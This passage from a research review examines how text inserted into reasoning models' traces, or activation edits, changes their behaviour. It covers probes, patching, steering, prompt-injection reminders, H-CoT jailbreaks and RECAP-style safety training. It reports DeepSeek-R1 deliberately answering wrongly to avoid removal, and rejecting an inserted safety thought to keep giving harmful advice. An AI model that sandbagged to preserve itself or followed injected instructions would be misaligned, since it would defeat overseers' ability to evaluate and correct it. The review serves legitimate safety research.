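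Lampinen and colleagues, who include Shanahan, also favour the role-play account over a change in the model's beliefs. The two-sided argument supports them, since a state that reverses whenever the speaker changes is less stable than a belief should be. It is weaker evidence of role-play in the other conversations, where the change built up in one direction. When the researchers added to the chakra script an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin for chakra questions recovered only partly. The margin for general questions fell, which they had not expected.

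The study covers only a few conversations. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals, and a 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The researchers could repeat only the opposite-day test on Qwen3 14B, because it scored near chance on the consciousness questions even with no conversation before them. Asking a question may also change the role the model is playing, and therefore the measurement.

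In the earlier trace, a researcher changed 17 × 6 = 102 to 17 × 6 = 112. If a truth probe scores 112 as correct, the model may have accepted the figure, or it may be writing as someone who made that mistake. The researcher could then have the model write as a teacher marking the calculation and probe it again. If the score for 112 dropped as soon as the speaker changed, the probe would be tracking the role the model was writing in.

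### Copying in the late layers

Earlier research seemed to offer a simpler way to tell what a model knows from what it copies. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models a series of labelled examples followed by a new item to label. All 11 models date from before reasoning models were in general use. In some prompts, every label was wrong in a consistent way. For instance, tomato, garlic and kale were all labelled "sport", and the model then had to label "beet".

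They followed the models' answers through the layers with a method known as the logit lens. A model normally turns only its last hidden state into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies the same final step to the hidden state h_ℓ at an earlier layer ℓ:

z_ℓ = W · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

LayerNorm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own output matrix, and z_ℓ contains a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores show roughly what the model would have output if it had stopped at that layer.

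In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were correct or wrong. The two accuracies diverged at a "critical layer", after which the wrong examples lowered accuracy. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. Disabling the layers after layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy with wrong examples from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered its accuracy with correct examples by only 1.5 percentage points.

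The researchers traced much of this to a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. These heads attended to the labels of earlier items of the same kind and made those labels more likely. Removing five of them, about 1% of GPT-J's heads, reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones by 38.9% on average across 14 datasets, while removing five random heads barely reduced it.

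The effect of disabling the late layers varies between models. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, it raised accuracy with wrong examples by less than one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. This makes it harder to conclude that models generally work out the right answer first and then copy the wrong one over it. If they did, a researcher could call inserted text merely copied whenever its influence appeared only in the late layers.

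Later work also suggests that "copying" is too simple a description. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, where the examples take the form 1 + 1 = 3. It describes both this task and the false labels as having two steps, with the model inferring the second step from the results of the first. It also identifies two more groups of heads that help process false examples. A model that has learned from off-by-one examples to answer 3 + 3 with 7 is applying a rule, and it can do so even if 7 has not appeared before.

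Lampinen and colleagues didn't find a late split of this kind in Gemma either. The reversed readings appeared as soon as the probe could identify factual answers, roughly a third of the way through the model, and continued through the later layers. The experiments differ in many ways, including the model and the kind of prompt, but they show that researchers can't use the layer where a change appears as a general test for copying.

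### Which internal states change the outcome

To find out whether a model uses some internal state, researchers can change it and see what happens. In patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy hidden states from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the copied states made a difference. Steering adds a fixed pattern v to the hidden state h:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. A negative α pushes the state the opposite way.

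Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, used patching to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. In their pilot, they ran a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on each of eight questions with and without reasoning. They then replaced the hidden states at the reasoning tokens with states from the run without reasoning. They measured how much this lowered the log-probability of a fixed answer, and compared the drop with the effect of patching an equal number of random tokens outside the reasoning.

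If D is the drop from patching the reasoning and D₀ is the drop from patching the other tokens, with negative values counted as zero, their influence score is

I = max(0, D − D₀) / (D + D₀).

For example, if D is 3 and D₀ is 1, I is 0.5. The researchers call 1 − I the "bypass" score because they take a low I to mean that the answer bypassed the reasoning.

Both factual questions scored zero, as did one of the three arithmetic questions and one of the three logic questions. The other arithmetic questions scored 0.08 and 0.13, and the other logic questions 0.37 and 0.56. (The paper's text gives an average of 0.166 and a maximum of 0.375, which don't match its own table. The average of the eight scores in the table is 0.142.)

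Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that answers often don't depend on the reasoning, but a score of zero doesn't establish that. If D is 5 and D₀ is 6, I is zero even though patching the reasoning greatly lowered the answer's probability. This may have happened on two of the questions with a score of zero, where the appendix reports large drops from patching the control tokens. The scores are also averages over layers. Four questions, including one of the arithmetic questions with a low average, reached the maximum score of 1 in at least some layers.

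The answers scored in the pilot were also very unlikely to begin with. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the most probable answer had a probability of about 5 in a million. The pilot is therefore more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about reasoning models. A researcher could apply the method to inserted text by patching only the tokens of the inserted argument and reporting D and D₀ separately.

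### Taking back an answer

A larger study used steering to find out what makes a model take back its own answer. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers from three non-reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York City might name Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. The researchers kept only the answers that the model contradicted when asked separate questions, such as where Clinton was born. They then placed each answer in the model's turn and let the model continue from there.

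This is a form of prefilling with on-policy text. The models retracted 1.5% to 25.8% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and question set.

Yang and Jia trained a probe to distinguish correct from incorrect answers on three other sets of questions. On the models' own answers, the probe was better at predicting whether a model would take an answer back than whether the answer was correct. They call what the probe measures the model's "momentary belief" to separate the model's own assessment from the facts.

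The steering vector was the average hidden state after correct answers minus the average after incorrect ones, and it changed the hidden state only at the last token of the answer. Steering towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, and steering towards "correct" reduced that to almost zero. The models also retracted correct answers, so the steering didn't help them find their mistakes.

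Part of the effect of steering was to keep the model writing. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B stopped immediately after 74% of its answers to questions like the one about politicians. When steered towards "incorrect", it stopped after only 0.2%, and usually went on to give details such as a birthplace. Adding "is" after the answer, without steering, raised the share of wrong answers that the model retracted from 25.8% to 57.4%. But "is" made almost no difference on questions about celebrities' children, so stopping early can't be the only reason the model fails to retract wrong answers.

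The researchers then used patching to find out how the steering worked. Attention weights set how much a later token draws on an earlier one, and value vectors contain the information it draws. They copied the weights and the value vectors separately from the steered model into the unsteered one. The table shows how many of its wrong answers Llama-3.1-8B took back, with "is" added in every case.

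| Change to the model | Questions with two conditions | Celebrities' children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 14.3% |
| Attention weights only | 59.4% | 15.7% |
| Value vectors only | 97.8% | 55.7% |
| Full steering | 97.2% | 82.3% |

The steering therefore worked mainly by changing the information that the answer passed on to later tokens, not by making the model attend more to the answer.

Yang and Jia also found cases where Llama had made a mistake partway through a school word problem. When they steered the model at the point of the mistake, it retracted the step and reached the correct answer in 20% of these cases. A researcher could run the same test on an inserted mistake. If the hidden state after 17 × 6 = 112 resembled the states after answers the model doesn't retract, and steering toward retraction made the model recalculate, that would be good evidence that the model had been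 treating 112 as settled.

### Editing the request instead of the text

The strongest effects come from Ou's haiku experiment, which edited activations and inserted no text. Ou tested six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and reported the results in a single-author preprint.

When the request was for a haiku about a cellphone, for instance, the edit added a pattern for "quark". Ou first removed a component that the topics shared, and edited only the last few positions of the prompt. The models then had to repeat the request word for word. In 47 of 48 combinations of a model and a pair of topics, they reported the topic from the edit.

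A general disturbance is unlikely to explain this. In one model, words for the added concept received an average probability of 0.84 across the answer, compared with 0.05 when the edit used a different concept. Damage to the words of the request doesn't explain it either. When Ou edited only a neutral instruction at the end, leaving intact the request and a warning that named the true topic, the model still misreported the topic in seven of eight cells.

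The most useful comparison for inserted text replaced the activation edit with an ordinary written request for the wrong topic, followed by the same warning. The model wrote about the topic named in the warning in six of eight cases. When the same kind of warning followed an activation edit, only 3% of haikus across four models were about the true topic alone. The text comparison used one 7-billion-parameter model and eight pairs of topics, but it is a good reason not to assume that inserted text affects a model as strongly as an activation edit does.

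Ou describes the result as a change in the model's belief about its request, and considers the objection that the edit only changed how the model perceived its input. Ou replies that the edit overrode a clear, unedited warning. A simpler possibility is that the edit made the model likely to write "quark" wherever it needed a topic, in the haiku or in the repeated request. The stories about users correcting themselves are evidence against this in some runs, but most of the warned traces contained no such story. A better test would ask a question that depends on the topic but can be answered without naming it, such as whether the user had asked for a poem about something that fits in a pocket.

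### What a probe can establish

A probe shows that information can be read from a hidden state, which is easy to achieve when the state has thousands of numbers and the classification is simple. Halawi and colleagues prefer the logit lens for this reason. It uses the model's own output step, so a correct reading at least lies along a direction the model uses to produce words. The probe that predicted refusals in Ri and colleagues' study and the sycophancy scores in Hao and colleagues' study have the same limitation, since neither shows that the model used what the researchers measured.

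Ou's preprint shows that a signal can look important but have no effect. After the edit, the model directed two to three times as much attention as usual to the true topic in the prompt, yet when Ou blocked that attention, the model still wrote about the added topic in every run. Without the edit, blocking it made the model lose the topic every time. The attention weights alone could have led someone to conclude that the edited model was reading the request with special care.

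A second test used the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model normally completes with "Mary". Researchers already knew which attention heads find and copy the name. After an edit that added "Alice", those heads still attended to "Mary" but produced "Alice", which showed that they were working as usual and that the edit had changed the content they passed on.

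Steering gives better evidence of use, but it can also mislead. When Ou applied a standard form of steering strongly enough to change the topic, the output mostly degenerated into repetition. Strong enough steering can put a model in a state it would never reach by itself. The same steering can also have different effects at different points in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma along a direction that made "Yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation, but made "No" more likely after the chakra script.

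Even when steering works reliably, the experimenter chooses the name for the direction. "Belief" is a reasonable choice in Yang and Jia's study, because the probe's training did not involve taking answers back, and the model's uncertainty was a much weaker predictor. But GPT-4-turbo wrote the incorrect answers in the training questions, so the direction might partly reflect whether the model would have given an answer itself. A model might disown an answer because it was unexpected, as Claude did with the prefilled word in Lindsey's test. Retraining the probe on correct and incorrect answers that the model itself produced would help separate these possibilities.

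The name also suggests more than the experiments tested. The models in Yang and Jia's experiments stood by an answer in one conversation and contradicted it in another. This resembles accepting the answer within a context more than believing it, although the conversation gave them no practical reason to accept it.

To study the blockbuster argument this way, a researcher would need an open-weight model that reliably prefers indie games. The researcher could train a probe on varied wordings, including negations, to predict which option the model is about to choose. They would then put the same neutral sentence after the argument and read the probe there, with the argument inserted in the trace, sampled by the model, or written by the user. Similar readings for the inserted and sampled arguments would be an internal form of parity.

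The researcher could then replace the hidden states at the neutral sentence with those from a run without the argument. If the model went back to indie games, the original states had helped to produce the blockbuster answer. If it still chose blockbusters, it might have drawn on the argument again, since the words would still be in the trace. Blocking attention to the argument after the neutral sentence would prevent that. If replacing the states also changed which studio the model chose for a prize, the same states would be affecting a related judgement, which the probe alone could not show.

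## Reminders and rules inserted to steer behaviour

Suppose a developer inserts "I should put the system's instructions first" into a model's reasoning and compliance rises. The developer may not care whether the model has adopted the rule or is only continuing from the sentence, but the difference starts to matter when the reminder conflicts with something else in the conversation.

### A reminder at the start of the trace

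*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a simple way to insert reminders. Software checks the trace as the model writes it. When the latest tokens match a chosen trigger, the software adds a prepared sentence and the model continues from there. The trigger can be the opening thinking tag, the closing one, or a word such as "wait". The researchers tried all three and mostly used the opening tag, which worked best.

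The method was tested on four open-weight models, three of them Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. One task used 500 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as writing an itinerary without commas. Inserting sentences such as "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas" into the models' reasoning raised the share of replies that obeyed every rule by 3 to 7 percentage points.

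The task with conflicting instructions, called SEP, gives the model a main instruction and data to apply it to. The data contains an unrelated instruction, which the model should ignore. The inserted reminder was to follow the instructions in the task block and none in the data block. The researchers also tried putting a reminder in the prompt. The table shows how often each model ignored the unrelated instruction.

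| Model | No reminder | Reminder in trace | Reminder in prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 50.2% | 46.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 31.4% | 36.2% | 43.4% |

The reminder in the trace helped every model and barely changed performance on the main task. But the table offers little evidence that words have more effect in the trace than in the prompt. Compared with the reminder in the prompt, the one in the trace did better by 3.2 and 4.0 points on two models, equally well on one, and worse by 4.8 points on QwQ-32B. These differences only roughly measure the speaker difference D, since the wording may also have differed. Using both reminders worked best in every case, but the model then read the rule twice, so a fair control would repeat the reminder in the prompt.

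A model may ignore an instruction because it struggles to carry it out rather than because it gives it a lower priority. The smallest model did best without any reminder, and the researchers suspect that it was less able to carry out the unrelated instruction.

To improve safety, researchers inserted "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" into the models' reasoning. The three R1-Qwen models had refused fewer than 20% of harmful requests, and the insertion raised their refusal rates by about 40 percentage points. The two larger ones still answered nearly all harmless requests. The inserted sentence doesn't mention refusing, so the models were not simply obeying an order. They may have used it as a premise about how such an assistant behaves. However, the sentence closely resembles the opening of a safety prompt Meta supplied with its Llama 2 models, so the R1-Qwen models may also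 have learned to associate those words with refusals.

### What the experiments measured

These results are changes in behaviour, comparable to C. The researchers also found, from attention maps, that later reasoning attended more to a reminder in the trace than to one in the prompt. They think this explains why the method works, but Ou's haiku experiment showed that a model can attend strongly to words that have no effect on its answer.

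The inserted sentence worked about as well with "you" as with "I". If the reminder worked because the model took it as its own resolution, "I" should have worked better. The researchers credit the models' ability to correct themselves, but a simpler explanation seems to be that the models follow an instruction in either form.

The main experiments did not use the other measures of adoption: deleting the reminder while keeping the reasoning that followed it, asking the model whether it had written the reminder, or challenging the rule later. The researchers also didn't ask the model to explain its behaviour, although Hao and colleagues did ask this in their work. The answer would reveal little about the missing commas, because the model could truthfully say that the user had asked for none. It would be more useful in the safety test.

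*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) inserts text that makes the model begin its reasoning by listing the instructions it intends to follow. A second insertion makes it revise the list at the end. The developer can then compare the model's stated intentions with its answer, but those intentions can change between the two lists. In one type of demonstration, a malicious instruction appears only in the revised list.

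### When the reminder contradicts the prompt

The informal study with the pirate sentence also tested a reminder that went against the prompt. The prompt told DeepSeek-R1 that the researcher would remove it if it performed too well, giving it an incentive to answer incorrectly. Its accuracy on marketing questions fell from about 95% to 5.8%. The researchers then began its trace with a statement that it was an honest model, could not lie and must always choose the correct answer.

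The vow did not stop the underperformance. In one published trace, the model begins its next sentence with "But" and recalls that the user wants a wrong answer. Reports of tampering rose by 10 percentage points, yet the researchers found no obvious case where the model worked out that someone had inserted the vow and refused to follow it. The model was often just confused, as it had been without the vow.

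This was one vow, tested on one model and one set of questions. The prompt also warned that the researcher altered the model's thoughts in half of the trials. That warning may have weakened the vow's effect, since Wang and colleagues found that such warnings increase resistance.

In another test, the system prompt told the model to answer every question with the most harmful option. It also warned that someone might tamper with the model's thoughts and told the model to point out any tampering. The researchers let the model reason about a medical question, cut the trace about halfway through, and added a thought about giving accurate and ethical advice. Harmful answers fell only from 100% to 92%. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the thought as tampering in 38% of runs, with a false-positive rate of 2%.

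In one run, about a patient with gout, the model called the safety thought a "foreign intrusion" that contradicted its programming, and went back to planning harmful advice. This doesn't show that the model was defending a commitment, because it could have been obeying its system prompt, which had supplied the harmful goal, the order to call out tampering and the phrase "foreign intrusions". Most of the harmful answers also came without any such rejection. Even if every run that flagged the inserted thought ended in a harmful answer, at least 54% of all runs (92 − 38) gave one without flagging it.

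The SEP results show that a reasoning model can take instruction from inside its own trace, although *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* states that it does not. The SEP reminder probably worked better because it supported the main instruction and came before any reasoning, while a hint inserted midway has to redirect reasoning already under way. The correct solutions that Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues inserted had the same disadvantage, and reminders in the safety experiments above also worked less well later in the trace. However, an informal comparison across five settings, including blackmail, found that inserting steering text at random points generally worked best, so the start may not always be the best place.

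### Training on flawed reasoning

Developers can also insert bad reasoning while training a model and reward the model for recovering from it. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how much a model follows another's reasoning. They took a weak 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning on 313 harmful requests and inserted the first 200 words of each trace into a 32-billion-parameter model's thinking. The larger model's share of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. When they inserted the larger model's own reasoning instead, the share stayed about the same, at 74.4%.

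Their training method, RECAP, gives the model unsafe reasoning on harmful requests and overcautious reasoning on harmless ones. The flawed openings come from other models, are up to 500 words long, and appear on half of the safety-related prompts. The model writes 16 continuations for each prompt, and a reward R depends on the final answer. The training signal for each continuation is

A = (R − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards).

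Suppose four of the 16 recover and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for the recoveries and −0.58 for the others. Training makes the recoveries more likely and the other continuations less likely. Training updates apply only to tokens after the inserted opening, so the model doesn't learn to write the flawed reasoning itself.

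The table compares RECAP with the same reinforcement learning without inserted reasoning, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same, with unsafe reasoning inserted | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers to disguised harmful requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
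| Helpful answers to harmless requests | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |

The researchers also inserted flawed reasoning repeatedly, letting the model recover and then telling it to start again before each new insertion. After three rounds, the model trained with RECAP still gave safe answers 97.4% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the model with ordinary training.

### Judgement of content or suspicion of style

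These scores could mean that RECAP teaches a model to judge what a passage recommends. But every opening inserted during training steered toward the wrong response, so a model could also earn rewards by distrusting any opening that seemed to be written by someone else.

Peng and colleagues have some evidence against the second explanation. They trained with reasoning from one model and tested with reasoning from another. Using a Llama model instead of a Qwen one to write the training passages made almost no difference, so the trained model wasn't reacting to the style of one particular model. RECAP also made self-reflection more common when no text was inserted. On disguised requests, it occurred in 74.2% of traces after RECAP and 43.9% after ordinary training. When text was inserted, 68.9% of first reflections came after the first quarter of the model's own continuation, so they were not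 just a reaction to the point where the inserted text ended.

In one example, special characters hid a request for designs for a rifle accessory. The RECAP model inferred roughly what the user wanted before concluding that helping could be illegal. It could not have reached that conclusion by looking for a foreign style.

A third possibility is that the model learns to rely less on its trace as a whole. When the researchers replaced the entire trace with unsafe reasoning, leaving the model no chance to correct it before answering, the Llama model still answered safely 98.1% of the time. It may have judged the reasoning while writing the answer, or paid more attention to the request than to the trace.

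Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar gap in an 8-billion-parameter model they trained with RECAP. With unsafe reasoning inserted, 99.4% of its answers were safe, but only 57.8% of its traces met their standard for safety-aware reasoning. They call such mismatches deceptive, but the evidence doesn't establish that. A model can decide at the answer stage without hiding anything, much as the models in Phan and colleagues' study gave correct answers after wrong traces.

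Their own method, SARA, also rewards the reasoning. For a harmful request, the reward is

R = ½ · R_trace · (1 − k/N) + ½ · R_answer,

where R_trace and R_answer are safety scores between 0 and 1, N is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the number of sentences before the first one that recognises the harm and acts on it. (If there is no such sentence, k equals N.) If that sentence comes after five of 20 sentences, R_trace is 0.8 and R_answer is 1, then R is 0.8. The share of safety-aware traces rose to 75.1%, while safe answers fell slightly to 97.4%. Rewarding an early objection could, however, teach a model to write the objection whether or not its answer depends on it, so the higher figure is not by itself evidence of better judgement.

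*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to recover from its own flawed reasoning, so noticing a foreign style is of little help. During training, a separate safety model reads the trace and marks the point where it first becomes unsafe. The software stores the text up to that point, and the model later has to recover from it.

They then tested the models on H-CoT, a set of attacks whose reasoning gradually makes a harmful request seem less serious. One model resisted 2.0% of the attacks after training with their version of RECAP and 23.5% after training with Self-ReSET. The other resisted 10.5% and 37%. This suggests that RECAP taught those models to recognise openly unsafe reasoning better than subtle versions of it. But Zhou and colleagues report 50% and 56% for RECAP on the same kind of attack, using different models that already scored 16% before training. SARA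 did hardly better in their tests, at 52% and 56%. Self-ReSET's higher scores in the first comparison are encouraging, but it still failed on most of the attacks.

A clearer test would insert sound and flawed reasoning into a trained model's thinking, each written in both the model's own style and a foreign one. A model that judges reasoning by its content should accept sound reasoning in a foreign style and reject flawed reasoning in its own. The test would also show whether this kind of training makes a model ignore useful reminders from its developer.

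### Whether adoption matters if behaviour improves

For a short answer, continuation may be all a developer needs. The developer can check directly that an itinerary has no commas, and the itinerary is just as good whether or not the model has adopted the rule. The software can insert the reminder again for every new request. Lasting adoption might even be a drawback, because the next user may want commas.

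The case for adoption depends on situations where nobody can check each answer or repeat the reminder at the right moment. The best-tested of these situations involve conflicting goals. Even with both reminders, R1-Qwen-32B followed about a third of the unrelated instructions in SEP, and the vow of honesty failed when a prompt gave a reason to underperform. But these failures don't show that an adopted rule would have done better, because a model could sincerely accept honesty as a premise and still give more weight to avoiding removal.

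The evidence on long tasks is indirect. In the safety experiments, reminders had less effect when inserted later in a trace. This suggests that reasoning becomes harder to redirect as it goes on, but doesn't show that an early reminder loses its effect. Chat software may also delete the trace, including the reminder, between turns. RECAP avoids that problem because training changes the model's parameters, but three rounds of inserted reasoning are far fewer than the hundreds of steps in a long task.

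A model might abandon an inserted rule when a user later challenges it, but this is mostly conjecture. A bare reminder gives the model no reasons to defend the rule with, though the model may have learned some in training. A researcher could test this by giving an agent a long task and inserting "I should put the system's instructions first" at the first step in some runs, at every step in others, and not at all in the rest. Late in the task, a web page would give a conflicting instruction and the user would argue for following it. In half of the runs with only the first reminder, the researcher would delete it after that step but keep the reasoning that followed. If the runs with the deleted reminder still followed the system's instructions more often than runs that never had one, and the model gave reasons that the reminder had not supplied, the model would have done more than continue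 from the inserted sentence.
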